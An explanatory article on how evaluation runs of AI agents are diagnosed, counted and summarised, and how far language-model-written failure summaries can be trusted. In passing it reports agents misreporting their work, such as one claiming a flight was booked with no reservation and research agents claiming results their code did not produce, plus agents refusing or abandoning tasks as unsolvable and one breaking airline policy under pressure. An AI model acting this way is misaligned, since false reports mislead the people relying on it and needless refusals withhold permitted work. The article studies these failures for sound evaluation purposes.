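# Summarising pass and fail patterns across many AI evaluation runs, and how far to trust a summary written by a language model

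## Runs, verdicts and what a claimed pattern asserts

An automated evaluation of an AI system consists of a set of tasks, a program that runs the system on each one, and a grader that marks the results. Developers and outside testers use such evaluations mainly on agents, which plan, call tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and act over many steps with little human help. One evaluation can produce thousands of records of attempts, some as long as a novel, and nobody reads them all. In 2025 several tools appeared that use language models to do much of the reading. The models note what went wrong in the failed attempts, collect the recurring faults and write a report. Engineers then change prompts, tools or code based on claims such as "the agent gives up early in a third of its failures".

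Laboratories use different words for the same things. Here, a *run* is one attempt by an AI system at one task. Its *transcript*, also called a trace, trajectory or log, is the full record of instructions, messages, reasoning, tool calls and what the tools returned. The *verdict* is the grader's pass or fail mark. A grader may be a set of software tests, an exact comparison with a stored answer, or an *LLM judge*, which is a language model instructed to grade. The *scaffold* is the code around a model that supplies its tools, prompts and working loop, so a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together. The *corpus* is all the transcripts under analysis, with their verdicts and other recorded data.

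A run's verdict can differ from what its transcript suggests. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that checks the database will fail this run, and someone who reads only the agent's closing message won't see why.

### What a pass rate leaves open

*Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, describes agents built on nine models that attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles with a hidden string to find. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 6,390 runs in total. Some of the failures had little to do with skill at security. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up on hard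 tasks, saying in about 30% of their messages that the task was unsolvable as given. Two agents had tool-call rates below 50%, although their instructions required a call every turn. These problems all count as failures in the pass rate, but each needs a different remedy.

A run can also fail because of a fault outside the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that chance variation made some results impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The scaffold changed along with the grading, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the bugs alone. Still, an engineer who responded to the 42%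 score by trying to improve the model's research skills would have been working on the wrong problem.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found something similar in τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service desk. Of its 50 tasks, 25 had errors: nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading faults. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was inevitable because the search for faulty tasks began with those that nearly every agent failed, but the researchers then checked the tasks by hand. They also found that two models with roughly equal scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, differed in a way that would matter to an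 airline, because GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the policy when a customer pressed it.

### From transcripts to a report

Summarising many runs usually takes four steps. First, a person or a model reads each failing run and writes a *failure note*, a short text on what went wrong. Notes that describe the same fault are then grouped together. The third step is a tally, often made with the help of a *scanner*, an automated detector that marks whether a run shows a given behaviour, either by matching text or by asking a language model. Finally, a *summariser*, the language model or system of models that writes the account, turns the groups and counts into prose. Some systems change the order. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Scale AI in which some model instances read a sample of typically 50 to 200 runs and propose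 hypotheses, and others test each hypothesis against the wider corpus before it goes into the report. Either way, the reader receives a summary of hundreds of runs, and a mistake at any earlier step can carry through to it.

### The five parts of a pattern claim

A *pattern* is a behaviour or fault that recurs across runs, described precisely enough to tell whether a given run shows it. A claim that a pattern exists has up to five parts, and summaries often leave some unstated.

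The description is the part everyone writes: "the agent refuses the task". It needs a rule for deciding which runs belong, and the rule does more work than it seems to. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, wanted to count refusals in security tasks. They began with a search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which missed refusals in other wording. They then gave a language model four categories:

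- no refusal;
- partial refusal, where the agent refuses at some point but still makes meaningful progress;
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so;
- critical refusal, where it persistently refuses and never tries.

On review, they found agents that had stopped on the grounds that the task was unsolvable or the test machine was broken, and they widened "indirect refusal" to include these cases. In the AI Security Institute's case study, resignation is a separate failure mode from refusal. Two careful teams could therefore report quite different refusal rates from the same transcripts without either being mistaken.

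The next part of the claim is the *prevalence*, the share of a set of runs that shows the pattern. The claim has to name both the set and the unit. For example, the Institute's 10% for refusals is a share of attempts, while its 30% for giving up is a share of messages, so readers can't compare the two figures directly.

Knowing how common a behaviour is in failed runs means little without knowing how common it is in other runs. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) gives a good example of such a comparison. From 32 runs of a coding agent, half of them successful, it estimates that in the last three turns, "reflection" made up 9.5% of the behaviour labels in unsuccessful runs and 2.8% in successful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points, so the gap could be large or barely worth attention. Passing runs are also an imperfect baseline. According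 to AgentLens, a study reviewed in *Failure as a Process* (2026), many passes come from brittle trial and error.

The last part of a claimed pattern is the cause, which the reflection example rightly leaves out. Agents may fail because they spend their final turns reflecting, but they may equally reflect because the work has already gone wrong. An engineer who trims reflection from the prompt is assuming the first explanation without saying so.

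### Symptoms, topics and broken environments

Summaries also report three other things as patterns of agent behaviour. One is the symptom, an event at the end of a run that many different faults could produce. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) categorises the 32 failures among 87 runs of a coding agent, and the largest category, with 18 failures, is "exceeded iteration limit without progress". The experimenters set the limit at 1, 2, 5 or 10 iterations to provoke failures. The category therefore records where the run stopped, which depended partly on their setting, and does not identify what the agent was doing wrong before then. The paper suggests that better error recovery could make agents considerably more reliable, which may be true, but a count of runs that hit a limit is weak evidence for it.

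A task topic can also be mistaken for a pattern of behaviour. In a corpus that Manglik and colleagues collected from SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet work, the agent passed about 27% of the tasks on individual cells and about 76% of those on whole sheets. From "The agent fails at cell-level tasks", an engineer learns where to look but not what happens there. Even a pattern that sounds like a behavioural fault can largely reflect the topic. In the same researchers' corpus of professional tasks in law, banking and consulting, 20 of the 21 runs that used no tools were law tasks.

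The third case is a fault in the test environment, such as missing packages, truncated tool output or a bug in the grader. Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with these faults first, since they confound any measurement of the agent. The problem an environmental constraint causes depends on the purpose of the test. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a tight token budget, which limits how much text the model may process. If the test is meant to measure general hacking ability, the limit makes the score a poor measure of it. The problem is instead whether the result carries over to real use if the test concerns one fixed combination of model, scaffold and budget.

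### A worked example: "silent computation failures"

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, each with one short answer. Manglik and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on it with web search, page retrieval and a Python interpreter, and collected 250 runs, one per question, of which 59 were correct and 191 incorrect. One finding, which they present as representative of their system's output, is that 84% of the incorrect runs that used Python show "silent computation failures", in which a program runs without errors but "implements the wrong mathematical model". According to the finding, cross-checking does not help because it tests for consistency inside the wrong framework.

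| Part | What the finding contains | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Code runs cleanly but models the problem wrongly | The summariser's wording |
| Rule | Nothing beyond the description | A model's reading of each run |
| Prevalence | 94 of 112 incorrect Python-using runs; 37.6% of all 250 | 112 and 250: recorded data. 94: a model's judgment |
| Contrast | 0 of 19 cross-checking runs detected the error; no figure for correct runs | A model's judgment |
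| Cause | Cross-checks never challenge the framework itself | A model's inference |

The denominator, 112, is reliable as a count. The log records whether each run called Python and what verdict it received, and Manglik and colleagues got the same number when they recomputed it from those records. They state that the numerator is a semantic judgment, which this audit cannot verify. The denominator also depends indirectly on model judgment, because an LLM judge issued the verdicts on this benchmark by comparing each answer with a reference. Recomputing the 112 therefore checks the count but not whether the verdicts were right.

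For each of the 94 runs, something had to judge that the mathematics was set up wrongly, on a question chosen to be hard for experts. In the system's standard configuration, Claude Haiku 4.5 extracts features from each run, so it probably made many of those judgements. It is a smaller and cheaper model than Claude Opus 4.6, which directs the analysis. A model that cannot solve the question may still recognise a bad set-up when the transcript makes it obvious, but it may also see a wrong answer next to clean code and infer that the set-up was wrong.

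The same 94 runs are 84% of the incorrect runs that used Python, 49% of all incorrect runs (94 of 191) and 38% of the corpus. All three percentages are correct, but 49% is probably the most useful for deciding what to fix first, and it is the one the finding omits.

The label "Implements the wrong mathematical model" adds little to the fact that the code ran and the answer was wrong. The denominator includes only runs that used Python and got the answer wrong. If the code also ran without errors and the question has one definite answer, the agent most likely set up the problem wrongly, though it could also have miscopied the result or used a false fact from a web page. The missing figure for correct runs would be of little help, because a run that models its problem wrongly will seldom get the right answer. The definition therefore nearly guarantees a contrast between correct and incorrect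 runs.

The finding leaves only 18 of the 112 runs for crashes and everything else, so an engineer planning to spend a week on better error handling has a reason to reconsider. But it does not distinguish agents that misread the question from agents that lacked a theorem or trusted a bad source, and these problems need different fixes.

The statement about cross-checking goes further, because it gives a reason why a safeguard failed and implies that the agent should derive the answer afresh from the question, by another route. The evidence is weak, though, since zero detections in 19 runs is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 15%. And if the 19 runs come from the incorrect ones, we would expect a result near zero however well cross-checking works, because a check that caught the error would often have led to a right answer, and the run would then not have been among the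 19.

Another finding in the same paper explains most of an agent's failures in the first round of a repair experiment on SpreadsheetBench. The agent wrote Excel formulas into cells through a Python library that stored them as text and never calculated them. According to Manglik and colleagues, this accounted for 84% of that round's failures. Anyone can check this by opening the output file and seeing whether a cell holds a formula where a value should be, without knowing the verdict or being good at spreadsheets. The remedy is also clear from the description. The researchers asked human experts to rate findings for this quality, which they called depth, meaning whether a finding explains the underlying mechanism or only describes the symptom.

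### Ways a pattern claim can be false

Some claimed patterns are invented and do not appear in the runs cited for them. Dubois and colleagues warn that model-based scanners sometimes report content that is clearly absent from the transcript, and they advise requiring the scanner to cite the relevant lines. Complete invention is the easiest kind of error to catch, because a reader only needs to open the cited runs.

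Overstatement is harder to spot because it starts from a real finding. A summary can overstate prevalence by dropping a few words. Without "Python-using", the finding on Humanity's Last Exam becomes "84% of incorrect runs", when the figure for all incorrect runs is 49%. A summary can also overstate scope, by turning a result from one model with one scaffold on one benchmark into a claim about how language models handle mathematics. Causes are the most tempting to overstate. Several studies of coding agents had reported that longer runs fail more often, but this doesn't justify telling agents to be brief. *Failure as a Process* reports that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 9,374 runs and found that the relation reverses after controlling for task difficulty. Hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures, and among tasks of similar difficulty the longer runs did better.

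A claim may also be true of the corpus but cite the wrong runs. Language models miscopy long random identifiers, so Manglik and colleagues gave their runs short ones, and then saw fewer references to runs that did not exist. When the citations are wrong, a reader who checks the cited runs may find nothing and reject a real pattern, or an engineer may use those runs as a test set for a repair and measure it on cases that never had the fault.

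In the remaining case, every claim in the summary is true but the largest pattern is missing. For example, a summary of τ-Bench Airline could accurately describe, with good quotations, how agents give in to insistent customers, but not mention that half of the tasks contained errors. Readers who checked the cited runs would find each claim supported. The evidence of the errors would be in other runs, which the summary would give them no reason to read.

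## Finding what went wrong in a single run

All the later counts depend on the failure notes, which are hard to get right because a failed run often contains several mistakes. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every misstep in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one model directs others that browse the web and handle files. They found 295 missteps, nearly seven per run. They found only 52 in 39 failed runs of τ-bench's simulated retail desk, where the tasks are more structured.

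### Four things that can look like the cause

In the following invented run, an agent has at most 12 steps to calculate a shop's March revenue from a file of orders and save the figure. The task description includes the number of valid orders in March, which is 391. The rule that cancelled orders do not count is in notes.txt, in the same folder as the orders file.

| Step | What happens | Role in the failure |
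|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists the folder and sees orders.csv and notes.txt | |
| 2–3 | It tries to open "order.csv", gets an error, and opens the right file | First error |
| 4–5 | Its script needs pandas, a Python library that the test machine lacks, so it rewrites the script without it | Fault outside the agent |
| 6 | It adds up all March orders, including cancelled ones, without having opened notes.txt | Decisive error |
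| 7 | It notices that it has counted 412 orders, not 391 | |
| 8–12 | It tries one date format after another until it runs out of steps | Symptom |
| Verdict | Fail: no saved figure | |

The *decisive error* is the one whose correction would have changed the verdict. If the agent had opened notes.txt before step 6, it would have counted 391 orders and very likely saved the right figure. A note could truthfully report any of the other three events, but an engineer who acted on it would waste the effort. Installing pandas would save two steps, and raising the step limit would mostly let the agent try more date formats.

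A fault outside the agent can also cause a run to fail, as the wrong reference answers in τ-bench Airline did. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A model told to find the agent's mistake will probably report one in those runs too.

Researchers define the decisive step differently. Barke and colleagues look for the earliest failure from which the agent never recovers. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, choose the failure whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. They also criticise Who&When, a widely used set of 184 failed runs, because its labels typically mark the first possible mistake, which a capable agent may later repair. Barke and colleagues found such a case, in which the agent recovered from the labelled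 error by switching tools and failed later because it had invented a file path. The same note can therefore count as wrong on one benchmark and right on another.

A run does not always have exactly one decisive step. In the invented example, opening notes.txt at step 8 would have worked about as well as opening it at step 5.

### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the agent

Whether a correction would have changed the verdict is a claim about a run that never happened. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test it by making the run happen. A model reads a failed transcript and names one step and one replacement action. The experimenters restore the environment to its state just before that step, execute the replacement, and let the original agent carry on, five times over. They then do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtract:

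causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The subtraction matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try by chance. When the experimenters picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 current models on 62 failures in a simulated back office of an online shop. The best model, Grok 4.7, reached a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. The lowest score was 32.3, but no difference between any two models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. So a strong model that reads the whole transcript can find a single action that would have rescued the run in roughly half of these cases. However, the failures were fairly clean, because the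 study kept only those that recurred when the agent tried again and excluded runs that ended at the step limit, as the invented run did.

One of the models, GPT-6 Luna, diagnosed all 62 failures a second time and named the same step in 74% of them. Its average score changed little (37.1 and then 33.5), but the effect on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. An engineer who reads one note should remember that the same model might well have named a different step on another reading.

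Taking the majority answer from several models is not a reliable substitute for a rerun. Across 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement with the other models and causal repair was only 0.43. GPT-6 Astra had the highest agreement, choosing the step the other models favoured on 87% of the failures, but it ranked eighth by causal repair.

### One reading, or one step at a time

The easiest way to write a note is to give a language model the whole transcript and ask what went wrong. Early results were poor. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced Who&When in 2025, reported that the best of three methods named the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models do better, but they still do much worse on long runs. In Barke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 found the decisive step in 80% of runs of Flash, a system that diagnoses cloud-service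 incidents, and in 33% of the Magentic-One runs. The median transcript had three steps for Flash and 33 for Magentic-One.

A natural improvement is to have the model comment on each step before it gives an overall verdict. Atla, which sells such tools, reports the most direct figures on this in *What works (and what doesn't) when automating error analysis* (2025). Its judge caught 55% of the failed runs when it read transcripts in one go, and 72% when it also commented on each step. These figures are less useful here than they look, because they measure whether the judge noticed that a run had failed, which an evaluation with a working grader already records. The post also gives no rate of false alarms, which matters because a judge that called every run a failure would catch 100% of the failed ones.

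The same post also reports that human reviewers agreed with the places the model flagged 88.5% of the time, but with its explanations of what was wrong there only 64.3% of the time. This bears more directly on failure notes than the previous result, because a summary is built from the explanations.

### Checking actions against rules

AgentRx gives the judge a log of rule violations as well as the transcript. It first converts the transcript to a standard format, then uses a language model to write rules from the tools' specifications, any policy document and what has happened so far in the run. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test to run. In one example, an agent reports that a shop has 11 T-shirt options available, and the rule's test is to recount them in the tool's output. Code checks the rules it can, and a model checks the rest. The judge then reads the transcript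 and the log, and names the critical step and one of nine causes.

The table compares a plain GPT-5 judge with the same judge given the violations. The last row covers runs that Barke and colleagues drew from nine other task settings.

| Runs | Median steps | Correct step: plain | Correct step: with violations | Correct cause: plain | Correct cause: with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail (39) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 43.6% |
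| Magentic-One (44) | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% | 35.6% | 41.7% |
| Flash (42) | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| Nine other settings (45) | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 55.6% |

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx achieves a 75% average improvement over earlier work in finding the step where a run went wrong. Its gain over the plain judge is substantial on τ-bench, where a written policy supplies many of the rules, but small on Magentic-One, which has no such policy. A cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all the rules at once, costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the plain judge. Both are cheap compared with human annotators, who took 20 to 24 minutes per run, but more than half of the causes named on the two sets with long runs were still wrong.

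A real violation can still mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the directing model planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. Much later, a safety filter blocked a step. AgentRx had evidence of the block, so it reported this symptom as the cause.

### Opening the files

Some faults do not appear in a transcript. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, had agents carry out 100 research tasks from initial idea to written report. Some agents claimed results that their own code did not produce. A reader can discover this only by comparing the report with the code and data.

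Three experts labelled 50 of the 800 runs against a list of 45 failure patterns. The researchers then compared the human labels with those of two judges, a single call to Claude Opus 5 with the transcript and an agent that could open the files, run code and search the logs.

| | Single call | Agent with files |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of human-labelled patterns found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Precision: share of reported patterns that humans confirmed | 70.2% | 85.4% |
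| Kappa: agreement beyond chance | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Fei and colleagues attribute the 17.2-point gain in recall to file access. That may well be the main reason, but the agent also had a detailed rubric, nine rules against common misjudgements, and an automatic checker that sent weak analyses back, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The experts had also refined the list of patterns over five rounds on the same 50 runs, so agreement on new runs could be lower. The reported accuracies of 84.6% and 92.1% sound better than they are. Together with the paper's other figures, they imply that about a quarter of all possible labels were positive, so a judge that reported no patterns would have been about 76% accurate.

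File access also helps a judge identify faults outside the agent, which are often hard to confirm from the transcript alone. The judge in *Verifying the Verifiers* runs code and tests in a copy of the environment to decide whether a failure came from the agent's limits or from a defect in the task, such as an ambiguous specification or a flaky test.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Many systems ask the model to choose from a fixed taxonomy of failures instead of writing a free description. One of the best-known taxonomies, MAST, has 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 transcripts of multi-agent systems, according to the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). A fixed list makes notes easy to count but limits which failures they can cover. When Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 of MAST's transcripts, it assigned 7.6% of them a cause with no counterpart in MAST's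 list.

People can apply such lists consistently if they train for it. On 30 runs, Barke and colleagues' three annotators reached an average kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Atla's annotators reached only 0.094 on a similar scale when they assigned error types from a fixed list, although they reached 0.865 on where the errors were. Barke and colleagues' annotators had shared guidelines and a checklist of yes-or-no questions, so they had learned to apply the categories in the same way. Their agreement does not establish that different categories correspond to different causes.

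Models also sometimes choose a label that is not on the list or that contradicts the verdict. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing machine-learning papers, a model was meant to give each run one of nine outcomes, and the researchers had to relabel 36 runs because of these errors. A few lines of code can catch both, so they should not reach a summary.

*Summarise-then-classify* can save money on long transcripts. One model call condenses the transcript, and another chooses a category from the condensed text, so the second call can only use what the first one kept. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) provides a task where this would matter. An agent must work out the laws of motion in a simulated world by releasing test particles and studying where they go. If the agent misses a hidden particle, it may never have released a test particle nearby, or it may have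 done so and ignored the odd motion that followed. The evidence for which of these happened is in the coordinates. A summary that keeps the agent's hypotheses but drops the numbers leaves the classifier with only the agent's own reading of the data, in which there is no hidden particle.

### Benchmarks with planted errors

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so several benchmarks use planted errors instead. For *Who&When Pro* (2026), Liu and colleagues replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, injected a fault there, and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the faults that made the run fail. This gave them 12,326 failed runs in which the decisive step is known because it is where they injected the fault.

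One problem with planted errors is that they can be recognisable from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-frequency classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or any other step, so it cannot detect that an action contradicts an earlier result. It still found the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, one of the benchmark's text-game agents, and in 95% of the runs of another system. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59% on ALFAgent.

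In ALFAgent's runs, the recorded reasoning also stops right after the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when they filled in plausible reasoning after the error, while the untrained judges lost at most 9. A high score on planted errors may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model diagnoses ordinary failures, especially if the model was trained on similar data.

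A second benchmark, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural failures. The word-frequency method found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 54.5% of the natural ones. The 54.5% figure is rough because AFTraj has only 55 natural failures, but it is a better guide to what a note-writer will face than any score on planted errors.

### The agent's own account

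Agents often end a failed run by explaining what went wrong, but the explanation may be mistaken, so it isn't a reliable substitute for the note. The agent in the invented run would probably have written that the dates in the file were inconsistent, because it spent its last five steps on that theory.

An agent's own account of why its run failed may be unreliable. Agents often correct mistakes they notice in time, so the mistakes that remain at the end of a failed run are disproportionately ones the agent missed. Its explanation also draws on the same false beliefs as its actions.

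Sometimes an agent has no way of knowing that its command was altered before it ran. A command passes through several programs first, and any of them can change it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 commands from developers' everyday sessions on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12% of the commands that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 81% of the time. When an error did appear, it referred to the agent's own text, so an agent could easily conclude that it had made a syntax mistake and rewrite a correct command.

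The reasoning recorded during the run is more useful than the explanation at the end. When Xu and Gao removed this reasoning from the ALFAgent transcripts, the three judges' scores fell by 42 to 46 points. Part of that drop may be because the wording of the planted errors gave them away, but the reasoning at each step at least records what the agent was trying to do at the time.

### How confused causes distort the shares

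Suppose 200 runs failed, 80 because the agent misread a tool's output and 120 because of a fault in the test environment. A note-writer correctly identifies 90% of the misreadings and 60% of the environment faults, and mistakes the rest for the other cause. It will report 120 misreadings (72 + 48) and 80 environment faults (72 + 8). Although 72% of the notes are right, they attribute 60% of the failures to misreadings when the true share is 40%, so the engineers will start with the wrong problem.

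In general, if *p* is the true share of misreadings, *s* the fraction of them that the note-writer identifies, and *t* the fraction of environment faults that it identifies, then

reported share = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)

The number of runs does not appear in the formula, so analysing 20,000 failures would give 60% again, with a narrower confidence interval. The shares are skewed when the errors run mostly in one direction. If the note-writer had misclassified 24 runs in each direction, 76% of its notes would have been right and the shares would have been exact. Checking a sample by hand can show the direction of the errors and make it possible to correct the counts.

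In practice, a judge's errors tend to be systematic. In Barke and colleagues' human labels for τ-bench, the most common cause of failure was a request that lacked necessary information, which accounted for 13 of the 39 failures. The judge with the checklist identified none of these, with or without the rule violations. Without the violations, it used failure to follow instructions as a catch-all. A summary based on its notes would have omitted the most common cause and overcounted another.

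Yang and colleagues found an even larger distortion in 102 failures from everyday use. In 56 of them, the agent wrote a correct command, but it was altered before it reached the program. A judge that read the transcripts blamed the model in 97 of the 102 failures, so it was wrong about at least 51 of those 56. A stronger judge would struggle with the same transcripts, because they record the command the agent wrote, not the one the program received.

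## Grouping many failures into a few patterns

Two notes on the same fault rarely use the same words, so someone has to decide which notes belong together before counting faults. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help label 240 transcripts of agents doing command-line tasks. They kept 238 distinct labels, almost one per transcript, and merged them into 12 categories. The final list mostly reflects how the labels were merged, and there are several quite different ways to merge them.

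### Turning notes into points

An *embedding* is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so notes about similar faults should lie close together when each list is treated as a point in space. A clustering algorithm divides the points into groups, and a language model then reads some notes from each group and names the group.

With *k-means*, the analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Every point ends up in a group, however badly it fits, and the algorithm returns *k* groups even when the points have no natural clusters. *HDBSCAN* groups points in dense regions and leaves the rest ungrouped, as "noise". The analyst sets the minimum group size instead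 of the number of groups, though the minimum has a large effect on how many groups are found.

Grouping notes by their embeddings is usually the cheapest way to group them with models. Embedding a short text costs far less than calling a large language model, which is then needed only to name each group.

The choice of text to embed matters at least as much as the algorithm. Embeddings of the task text group all the spreadsheet tasks together, whatever went wrong in them. Embeddings of the agent's output tend to reflect its format and length. Embeddings of the failure notes come closest to grouping by fault, but they also reflect the note-writer's favourite phrases and any task details in the notes.

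Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a system that generates test questions for a language model and groups the ones the model gets wrong. They embed each question together with a model-written description of the error, because questions alone would cluster by subject. They define a failure mode by how the model fails rather than what the input is about, but one cluster they highlight among GPT-5.2's failures, "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", still looks more like a topic.

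HDBSCAN also left between 31.7% and 50.5% of the cases unclustered across five of the models that Huang and colleagues tested. If half the failures are unclustered, a cluster with 20% of the clustered failures contains only 10% of all failures.

### Naming a cluster

The model that names the clusters usually reads only a few notes from each one. If these are the most typical notes, they don't show where the pattern stops, so the name may be too broad.

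To limit this, Huang and colleagues show the naming model a few failures, for example three, from the centre of the cluster. They also show it failures from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. For very small clusters, the naming model reads every failure.

Suppose the central runs in a cluster all show an agent repeatedly trying to install a package on a machine without network access. A model given only these runs might name the cluster "cannot handle missing packages". If the model is also given a failure from the cluster's edge and a similar run that passed, it can compare the two. In the passing run, the package was also missing, but the agent used Python's standard library instead. This shows that a missing package doesn't have to cause failure, so the model can narrow the name to "keeps trying to install a package that the machine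 cannot download".

Five annotators with a computer science background rated the resulting descriptions on a five-point scale. The descriptions averaged 4.27 for faithfulness (whether the cases supported the description) and 4.37 for specificity. These are good scores, but the annotators judged each description against several representative failures, and an overly general description would also seem to fit those. All the scored descriptions were written with the edge cases, so we can't tell from the scores how much the edge cases helped.

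### Settling the categories before assigning the runs

CLEAR, an open-source tool from IBM, asks a model for a list of categories first and then decides which of them apply to each run. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, start with a judge model that writes a critique and a score for each response. In the version that relies on language models throughout, the grouping then has four steps:

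1. A model shortens each critique to a standard form.
2. A model reads the short versions in batches and proposes recurring issues.
3. A model removes duplicates and consolidates the list.
4. A model goes back to each critique and matches it to one or more issues on the list.

The first and last steps each need one call per critique, so grouping *N* critiques takes about 2*N* calls. For 500 critiques that is about 1,000 calls, on top of the 500 that the judge needed to write them. The benefit is consistency, since the model compares every run with the same finished list. The second step is the weak point, because the model can't assign runs to a category that isn't proposed there. If the model reads the notes in ten batches and a fault appears once in each, it may not identify the fault as a recurring issue in any of them.

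*Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) extends the tool to agents. The judge criticises every step as well as the whole transcript, and CLEAR groups the critiques separately for each component of the agent. This is expensive on long runs but can make the categories much more useful. In CUGA, an agent that completes tasks by calling many different apps, invented functions appeared mainly in the planning components, while one of the components that plan code ignored every page of results after the first. An engineer who knows which component is at fault may only have to edit one prompt.

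### Building the list one note at a time

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build categories while sorting the failures. A model first writes a note on the most important issue in each failed output. It then takes the notes one by one and decides whether each fits an existing category. If it does, that category's count goes up by one. If not, the model writes a name and a short description for a new category.

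With 500 notes and 12 final categories, this takes about 510 calls after the notes are written, roughly half as many as CLEAR, but the calls can't run in parallel because each decision depends on the list so far. The model also writes each category's description from the first note in it, and later notes change only the count, so the result depends on the order of the notes.

Take four runs with these notes:

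- A: "retry loop on a missing package"
- B: "missing package"
- C: "timeout after a retry loop"
- D: "wrong file path"

The table gives a plausible outcome for each of three reading orders.

| Order | Categories, with the notes in each |
|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | Missing package (A, B); Retry loop (C); Wrong file path (D) |
| C, A, B, D | Retry loop (A, C); Missing package (B); Wrong file path (D) |
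| A, B, C, D | Retrying over a missing package (A, B, C); Wrong file path (D) |

In the first order, "Missing package" is the only group that exists when the model reaches note A, so the model puts A there. In the second, it puts A in "Retry loop" for the same reason. An engineer with the first list would probably start by installing the package, and one with the second would change how the agent handles repeated errors. In the third order, the model groups A, B and C together, although B and C have nothing in common except a resemblance to A.

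A second pass over the notes would solve part of the problem if the model could assign each note to several categories from the finished list. The first two orders would then both give two runs with a missing package, two with a retry loop and one with a wrong path. This would not fix the third order, where the two faults never became separate categories.

### Splitting a group until someone can act on it

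Any of these methods can produce a group such as "tool errors, 120 runs", which is too broad to be much use to an engineer. The next step is to group those 120 notes again, and to keep splitting any subgroup that is still too broad. Splitting can reasonably stop when an engineer could name one change that would fix most of the group.

Running the same algorithm on the same embeddings with a smaller minimum group size splits the runs more finely but adds no information about them. It usually helps more to reread the group's transcripts with a narrower question, such as "Which tool returned the error, and what did the agent do next?", and then group the answers. This takes at least one more model call per run at each level, and the transcripts are much longer than the notes.

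Because a group can always be split again, analysts risk splitting too far. After three rounds, a category may contain only six runs and differ from its neighbour only in wording. Analysts who split a group should check that the subgroups need different fixes, and merge them again if they don't.

### Patterns as short programs

A category can also be a program that checks whether an output has a particular fault. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) presents PALLA, a method that uses such programs, called filters, to stop models from producing invalid code or other bad outputs. The filters also describe a model's habitual errors.

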